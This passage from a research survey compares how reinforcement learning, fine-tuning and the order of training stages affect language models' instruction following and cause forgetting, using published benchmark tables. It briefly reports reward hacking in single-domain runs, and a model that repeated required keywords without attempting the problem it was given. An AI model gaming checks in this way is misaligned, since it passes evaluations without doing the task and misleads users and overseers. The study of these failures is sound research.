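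Experiments that change the length directly are better evidence. When Fu and colleagues forced a distilled 1.5B model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop, soft accuracy on the GSM8K items declined. They also trained that model further with GRPO under different limits on rollout length:

| Maximum rollout length | MathIF hard accuracy | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
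| No further training | 17.1 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3 | 39.8 |

The paper describes this as a trade-off between reasoning and obedience, and the results at the shortest and longest limits seem to fit that description. But the 4,000-token run gained 3.9 points in mathematics and lost only one MathIF item. Raising the limit from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens did not improve the mathematics score further.

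Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, without changing the model's weights. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore obey many constraints that it normally broke, so much of what looks like a lost skill may be a failure to use that skill after long reasoning.

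Repeating the constraint before the answer could also separate the two kinds of loss in a further-trained model. If INTELLECT-2 and QwQ-32B scored the same with the constraint repeated, longer or different reasoning would explain any gap between them without the repetition. A gap that remained would point to damage from the training itself.

### Overwriting by fine-tuning

The largest losses on IFEval follow SFT on written reasoning. Fu and colleagues compared three such models with the instruction-tuned models they came from:

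| Instruction-tuned model | IFEval | After SFT on reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0 | s1-32B | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0 | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1 |

These drops of 12 to 23 points reflect both overwritten instruction tuning and the harm from reasoning at answer time. They are much larger than any drop in this section that followed RLVR alone, so when a "reasoning model" ignores instructions, the cause may be distillation more than reinforcement learning.

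In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the loss of instruction following depends on the data and on how long training lasts. They fine-tuned base models on mathematics alone. IFEval scores fell early in training, then recovered in several models over eight passes through the data. The table gives final scores.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | InternLM2.5-20B-Base |
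|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Lower-quality solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

Removing the reasoning from otherwise identical training solutions raised every model's instruction-following score by 3 to 7 points. This fits the idea that long reasoning interferes with instruction following, although the models trained without it presumably also reasoned less during the test. The low-quality solutions lowered scores far more than the long reasoning did, so the subject of the training data explains only part of the decline.

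RLVR on mathematics can't be expected to repair instruction following that earlier training has damaged. In *TUDUM* (2026), a project to make Qwen3.5-27B reason in Turkish, the IFEval score dropped sharply after SFT, and reinforcement learning on mathematics did not restore it. Such training doesn't reward obeying constraints, so nothing pushes the score back up. The missing reward is a weaker explanation for a decline during RLVR, because answers with the same result get the same advantage whether or not they obey the constraints. For the score to fall, training must also favour something that conflicts with obeying them, such as a fixed answer format.

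### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little

Several teams have measured IFEval scores before and after reinforcement learning on other tasks, starting from instruction-tuned models. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 59.9% before GRPO, 60.8% after GRPO on one mathematics data set, and 59.2% after GRPO on another. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 78.6% to 78.4%. Out of 541 prompts, these changes amount to a gain of five and a loss of four for the 3B model, and a loss of one for the 14B model.

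In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. They then measured its average score on six unrelated tests, including IFEval. As accuracy on the new task rose, the average stayed almost flat with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after the mathematics training.

In their experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from where they started, as measured by the KL divergence

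KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training. A curve based on this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small network that classified images of digits as odd or even.

The digit task shows why the two methods differ. Any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture of a 4. Suppose the network answers 4 half the time, 2 a tenth of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning scales up the correct answers the network already gives, to 83% for 4 and 17% for 2. SFT on data that labels every even picture 0 trains the network to answer 0, which it never did before. When Shenfeld and colleagues built SFT labels that stayed as close as possible to the network's own answers, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's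 advantage therefore comes from staying close to the starting model, which it does by default because it learns from its own samples.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their training tasks included Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and their tests for forgetting included IFEval. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty. This counts somewhat against Cheng and colleagues' theory that a weak penalty is what lets RLVR preserve alternative strategies.

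Neither study settles what happens to a heavily RL-trained model, because both started from ordinary instruction-tuned models and trained them for only one or two passes through the data. *RL's Razor* also averages six tests, which could hide a loss on one of them. Its SFT solutions in mathematics came from DeepSeek-R1, whose style is very different from a 3B model's.

The KL measure gives some reason for caution about long runs. If a model uses a rewarded approach 90% of the time and another approach 10% of the time, training that raises the 90% to 99% produces a divergence of 0.14. Raising it further to 99.9% increases the divergence to 0.37 but adds less than one percentage point of accuracy. If the forgetting law holds that far, further training on nearly solved problems would bring little benefit and growing side effects, much as Hu and colleagues saw in their second pass through the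 mathematics data.

### Rewarding obedience directly

Many constraints are as easy to check as a mathematics answer, so a model can be rewarded directly for satisfying them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used GRPO on prompts with up to six constraints and rewarded the model for each one it satisfied. They tested the trained models on IFEval and on IFBench, their set of 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

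| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT and preference tuning | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

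The base models, trained with a prompt that encouraged them to reason first, ended up slightly below the instruction-tuned models on IFEval and above them on IFBench. Reasoning can therefore help a model follow instructions when the reward depends on following them. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) supports this, since its model scores higher on IFBench with thinking mode on. The harm that Li and colleagues measured may have occurred largely because the models had never been trained to reason about constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also reports substantial gains from rewarding instruction following in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

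Training Tülu only on constraints barely lowered its GSM8K score, from 84.3% to 83.2%, but reduced its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme case, a prompt asked for the best price reduction at a flower shop and required certain keywords and a minimum length. The model kept repeating the keywords and never attempted the problem.

Pyatkin and colleagues countered this with a second reward model that judged the whole answer. An answer that met constraints gained a point if the judge rated it highly and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared.

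### Overfitting to IFEval

IFEval has only 25 constraint templates, and developers can generate any number of training prompts from them. When Pyatkin and colleagues introduced IFBench, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on the new test. IFBench's constraints are also harder, so the gap alone doesn't prove overfitting, and the training experiments are stronger evidence of it.

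The team trained Tülu on 29 new constraint types plus between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. Adding more of IFEval's constraint types raised the IFEval score but barely changed the IFBench score. The range of numbers used in a constraint also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well or better.

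A high IFEval score can therefore reflect skill with particular templates. Two of the team's GRPO runs from the same Tülu checkpoint scored 89.7% and 92.2% on IFEval but 30.6% and 44.6% on IFBench. This also weakens the evidence on forgetting, because most of the studies above tested only IFEval. A model trained on IFEval's templates might keep its score through mathematics training while getting worse at constraints it has never practised.

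### Current models

Scores published in 2026 show how much recent models differ on IFBench. *Rufus-Air* compares several open models of about 100 to 120 billion parameters. The Rufus-Air team tested all of them itself except Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, whose scores come from other public sources.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 91.3 | 68.6 |
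| GPT-OSS | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 |

The table also gives instruction-following scores that are missing from Prime Intellect's own results. INTELLECT-3 scores 3.5 points below GLM-4.5-Air on IFEval and 4.3 points below it on IFBench, although it scored higher on mathematics and code in Prime Intellect's tests. This would be expected if INTELLECT-3 was trained too little on following constraints, but the two models also had different SFT.

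Rufus-Air, built on the same base model as those two, shows that earlier RLVR need not block later improvement. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on code, then on instruction following. The instruction-following stage raised IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8% and IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5%. The team found that instruction training produced larger gains when it started from the checkpoint after reasoning RLVR than from the one after SFT. They did not publish IFEval scores from before the reasoning stage, so whether that stage had lowered them is unknown.

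High IFBench scores may become less informative, because Pyatkin and colleagues released their training constraints and developers can write more in the same style. The Rufus-Air team found and removed 130 SFT examples that overlapped with IFBench prompts. *LIFT* (2026) points out that the constraints in both IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole answer and leave out requirements on its content. Real requests often concern one part of an answer, such as a short summary at the top of a long report.

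Results can also differ by language. In *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a first round of reinforcement learning raised the English IFEval score by 16.5 points but lowered the score on a Hindi version by 2.1. A further round raised the Hindi score from 50.6% to 72.3% and the English score by another 4.1 points, but the MATH score by only 2.0. The further round still improved the model a lot, but mostly in areas where the first had not helped.

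## Nemotron-Cascade and Olmo 3: further training across many domains

Some developers plan several rounds of reinforcement learning from the start and train on something new in each round. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-Cascade models on preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering, in that order. The Olmo team mixed its domains in one run and later made that run three times as long. Both groups' models kept or improved most of their abilities, although similar sequences have sometimes destroyed earlier skills in controlled experiments.

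### Nemotron-Cascade: one domain at a time

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, started from the base models Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. They first carried out SFT with DeepSeek-R1-0528 as the teacher, then five stages of reinforcement learning, the first these models had received:

1. Preference training, for about 800 steps. A reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers, scored each answer.
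2. Instruction following, for about 800 steps.
3. Mathematics, in phases that raised the length limit from 24,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 40,000.
4. Competitive programming, on 9,800 problems.
5. Software engineering, in which the model repaired bugs and the reward measured how closely its repair matched a human one.

Every stage used GRPO with no KL penalty and one update per batch of rollouts. The table gives the 8B reasoning model's scores after each stage. ArenaHard measures general answer quality, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and SWE-bench Verified measures how well the model repairs real software.

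| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Preference training | 89.9 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 42.1 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 39.8 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Code | 85.4 | 83.1 | 41.8 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
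| Software engineering | 85.8 | 83.7 | 41.4 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

All six scores ended well above their level after SFT, and most of each stage's gains remained after the later stages. Mathematics training did not lower IFEval scores in the 8B model, the 14B model or a third version that could also answer without reasoning.

Preference training accounted for 10.6 of the 14.7 points gained on LiveCodeBench, although the team had removed programming problems from that stage. This training made the model's reasoning much shorter and less repetitive. After SFT, small models often ran out of tokens, so part of the 10.6-point gain probably came from completing solutions that the model could already find.

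The mathematics stage followed about 1,600 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks and still raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.9 points, though 2.8 of those points only recovered a loss from the previous stage. The earlier training had therefore left room for improvement in mathematics. The 14B model, which entered the stage at 82.3%, gained just one point.

### Why the stages did little damage

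Wang and colleagues give four reasons for the limited forgetting:

- The model trains on its own answers, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns rewards.
- The reward concerns the outcome and does not force the model to imitate particular text.
- The domains reward similar qualities, such as accuracy and brevity.
- The team kept the prompts of different domains apart and moved from general skills to specialised ones.

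The team did not test these reasons separately. The point about practice explains why mathematics training preserves habits useful in mathematics, but it explains less about skills such as creative writing, which mathematics problems hardly exercise. The fall of 20.8 points on IFEval shows that forgetting can be severe when rewards conflict. The team attributes that fall to a reward model that favoured answers people like over answers that obey every constraint, and to training prompts that resembled IFEval's.

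To avoid the reverse problem in the next stage, the team combined the two rewards:

r = 1 + σ(z) if the answer meets every constraint, and r = 0 otherwise

Here z is the reward model's score relative to the other answers in the group, measured in standard deviations, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer that meets the constraints gets 1.5 if its quality is average and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation below average. An answer that breaks a constraint gets 0, even if it is well written. With this reward, ArenaHard fell by only 3.6 points while IFEval rose by 37.8.

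The order of the training stages also mattered. In early trials, the team trained on mathematics and code before preferences, but found that starting with preferences gave the mathematics stage a stronger model to build on and reduced the number of steps that stage needed. For the version that could answer without reasoning, putting instruction following before preference training gave much worse results.

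After each pass through the mathematics data, the team dropped the problems that the model had always or never solved. It then put back 1% of the solved problems, in case the model forgot them, and 10% of the unsolved ones. About 90% of the training samples then gave the model a learning signal.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: the drift that remained

Nvidia's next model, from March 2026, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* acknowledges that ordering the training stages carefully reduces forgetting without eliminating it, and that scores fluctuated more as the number of training environments grew. Some RLVR stages lowered entropy and shortened the model's reasoning, which hurt its performance in mathematics. Preference training could still weaken instruction following somewhat.

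The team changed the order in response. It trained instruction following first, for about 180 steps, with no reward model to protect answer quality, and then ran a short stage on science questions, tool use and structured output. Preference training came later because the new reward model, which reasons about two answers before scoring them, hardly affected instruction following. The team could therefore improve instruction following as much as possible and repair answer quality afterwards. It concluded that no single order suits every model.

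Between these stages, the team added multi-domain on-policy distillation, which trains the model to match whichever earlier checkpoint was best in each domain. The teacher for mathematics was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. The teacher for general answer quality was a copy of that checkpoint that had then received only preference training. For the skills trained in the instruction-following and mixed stages, the teacher was the checkpoint that had just finished those stages.

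One update works as follows:

1. The team draws a prompt from one domain, and the current model, called the student, writes an answer.
2. The teacher for that domain reads the same answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token.
3. Each token gets its own advantage: a = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token).
4. The algorithm discards tokens for which the program that generates answers and the program that updates the model disagree about the student's probability by more than a factor of two.
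5. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.2, the advantage is −2.30. Unlike GRPO, distillation does not depend on differences in reward between answers, so the student can learn from problems it always solves or always fails. The team got similar results with a single answer per prompt.

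Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. In a comparison on mathematics alone, distillation raised AIME 2025 from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. That difference is less than a third of one problem. The results on a newer version of ArenaHard are clearer:

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
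| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Counting only the student's steps makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because the teacher had already been through preference training. The advantage also shrinks to zero as the student comes to match its teacher, so distillation is better suited to recovering and combining abilities than to creating new ones. In mathematics, it returned the model to a level it had reached before reinforcement learning began.

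After distillation, the team did more preference training and trained the model on long documents, code and software engineering. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench after the instruction-following stage and 82.9% at the end of training, so it kept that skill through the later stages. The team still had to limit some stages. It kept a KL penalty during the later preference training to protect other abilities, and it stopped training on long documents after about 30 steps because the model's answers were quickly getting longer.

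### Olmo 3: all domains in one run

After SFT and preference tuning, the Olmo team trained its 32B reasoning model with reinforcement learning on four domains together. The training set contained about 105,000 prompts: 30,000 each in mathematics and instruction following, 23,000 in programming and 21,000 in general conversation. Programs checked the answers in the first three domains, and Qwen3-32B graded the conversations from 0 to 1.

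Ettinger and colleagues used their 7B model to compare this mixture with training on single domains. When they trained only on instruction following, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. The mixture achieved a similar IFEval score while keeping the AlpacaEval score high. It also produced lower training reward in each domain than single-domain training, but equal or better benchmark results. The team suggests that part of the extra reward in single-domain runs comes from reward hacking, which a varied mixture makes harder.

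#### The extended run

The team released the first version, Olmo 3 Think, after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the run with the same data for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (about 113,000 GPU-hours) and released the result at step 2,300 as Olmo 3.1 Think. In the table, OMEGA is a set of math problems and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Benchmark | Before RL | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Change in the extension |
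|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | +3.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +5.6 |
| OMEGA | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | +2.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | +4.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | −0.2 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | +4.8 |
| IFBench | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | +20.5 |
| GPQA | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | −1.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | −5.1 |
| Safety tests | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | +14.8 |

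The domains did not saturate at the same time. LiveCodeBench scores stopped improving after 750 steps, while AIME 2025 scores rose faster per step in the extension than before it. The gain on IFBench is about seven standard errors by Wang's rule. The IFBench test constraints were new to the model, although the training set included others in the same style. ZebraLogic scores improved without a separate training set of logic puzzles, but some of the mathematics problems resembled puzzles.

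The AlpacaEval score fell through both parts of the run, cancelling the whole gain from preference tuning. The drop is nearly three times the standard error implied by the variation the team measured between repeated tests. It happened even though conversation made up a fifth of the training prompts, so mixing domains at best slowed the loss.

Narrow continuation had done much less for QwQ-32B, whose AIME 2025 score barely moved and whose IFEval score fell slightly. Olmo 3 did better on IFEval because its team rewarded instruction following directly. In mathematics, the difference is likely due in part to the amount of earlier training. Olmo 3 had only 750 steps behind it, and the extension tripled that. Under the log-linear law, tripling the training brings about half the gain of a tenfold increase, far more than the short ProRL continuation could have brought. Olmo 3 Think was therefore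 not a heavily RL-trained model in the sense that QwQ-32B was, and its extension is better evidence that the original run stopped too early than that further training can overcome saturation. Ettinger and colleagues stopped the extension at step 2,300 because they ran out of computing time, and noted that performance had not fully saturated.

A continuation on mathematics and code alone, from the same 750-step checkpoint, would have shown how much the other domains contributed.

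### When one domain erases another

Controlled experiments show that sequential training can easily go wrong. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and conversation, going through each data set twice. Neither model had been through reinforcement learning before. The scores are averages over three tests per domain, and one of the conversation tests can give negative scores.

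| Training | Llama, mathematics | Llama, conversation | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then conversation | 32.1 | 31.0 | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Conversation, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Both mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Mixed, surgery on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Mixed, surgery on each module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 60.0 | 50.6 |

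When mathematics came second, Llama's conversation score collapsed. Qwen's fell much less, from 47.9 after conversation training alone to 41.0.

For Qwen, mathematics training did even more harm when it came first. The model then scored 38.3 after the conversation stage, 9.6 points below a copy given only the conversation training. The two copies differed only in the RLVR on mathematics, so this is unusually direct evidence that one round of RLVR can make the next less effective. The cause may be low entropy, since entropy fell during mathematics training and stayed lower than usual throughout the conversation stage. When conversation training came first, it lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points.

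In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar effects within reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier reinforcement learning, on 5,000 problems per domain.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
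| All mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

In the worst order, the model scored 24 points lower on logic than a model trained only on logic, even though it had practised logic last. So the earlier stages had hindered new learning as well as weakening old skills. But earlier training can also help. The science score was 40.8% when the model trained on mathematics before science, compared with 38.3% when it trained on science alone.

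When training on mathematics followed training on science, the model's score on GPQA, a science test, fell by 12.9 points to 25.4%. Guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25%, so the model had lost nearly all its advantage over chance. The untrained model had scored only about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the later fall may also be due to answer format.

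### A long sequence of agent tasks

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a base model in four stages: mathematics, web search, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. Natural Questions tests search and τ³-Retail tests customer service.

| After | AIME 2026 | Natural Questions | τ³-Retail | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
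| Mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| Customer service | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Instruction following | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The customer service stage erased the gains in mathematics and nearly all the gains in search. Reinforcement learning may not have caused these losses, because the stage began with SFT to teach the model how to call up to 15 tools. However, the search stage also began with SFT, and it lowered the AIME score by only 2.5 points.

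The last stage used only reinforcement learning and included no search training, yet the search score more than doubled. Much of the skill must therefore have survived the customer service stage, though the model was no longer using it. The team also ran each later checkpoint on text that the mathematics checkpoint had written. Nearly all the tokens that the mathematics checkpoint had predicted with high confidence were still the later checkpoints' top predictions, and the changes were concentrated where its confidence had been low. This is consistent with the idea that training on one task changes which approach a model uses on another.

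### Gradient surgery and replay

Cai and colleagues tried to prevent such interference by changing the update itself. When a batch mixes two domains, each produces its own gradient. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product g₁ · g₂ is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part of each:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

Suppose a model has only two weights, and training on mathematics pushes them by (1, 0) while training on conversation pushes them by (−1, 1). Adding the two gradients gives (0, 1), which makes no progress on mathematics. Gradient surgery changes them to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), helps both domains.

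Earlier versions of the method compared the gradients of the whole model. Cai and colleagues applied it separately to each part, such as the attention block of one layer, so that a conflict in one place would not restrict learning elsewhere. Both versions beat plain mixing overall. The part-by-part version had only a small advantage over the whole-model version, averaging 0.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen across all the tests.

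A simpler remedy is replay, which keeps some of the earlier tasks in later training. *ACLArena* points out that replay takes a lot of resources for agents, because developers have to keep every old environment and its reward system running. It instead proposes fine-tuning on stored successful attempts from all the domains, then using reinforcement learning to train a small set of extra weights for each domain, so that the domains no longer compete for the same weights in the final stage. A router selects the right set for each task.

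### Where developers start a new round

The simplest choice is to keep training the model that has already been through reinforcement learning, as the Olmo team did for Olmo 3.1 and Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3.1. This keeps the benefit of the earlier training, but also any narrowing or loss of skills it caused.

Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 from a base model, although it already had Nemotron-3-Nano, a finished model built on the same base with its own reinforcement learning. The team reused much of Nemotron-3-Nano's training data but repeated all of post-training. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 82.9% on IFBench and 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 71.5% and 68.3% for Nemotron-3-Nano. New SFT data accounts for an unknown part of the difference. Applying the same reinforcement learning to the finished Nemotron-3-Nano would have shown whether starting again was worthwhile.

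Other developers train specialist models and then combine them. According to the ACLArena team's survey of technical reports, DeepSeek-V4 merges its expert models mainly through distillation from several teachers, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 also learns from several teachers. Z.ai used distillation as the last step in training GLM-5, to recover abilities that earlier stages had weakened. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft fine-tuned a model on selected answers from its specialists. It then used a light round of reinforcement learning to adjust safety and style, keeping some science and programming problems in the mix to preserve reasoning.

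Specialist models let a developer train hard on each domain without worrying about the others, and they provide a good checkpoint to return to if a later stage does damage. The difficulty then lies in merging them, because a single set of weights still has to hold all the skills. In the ACLArena comparisons, recovering one ability in a shared model could still weaken another.
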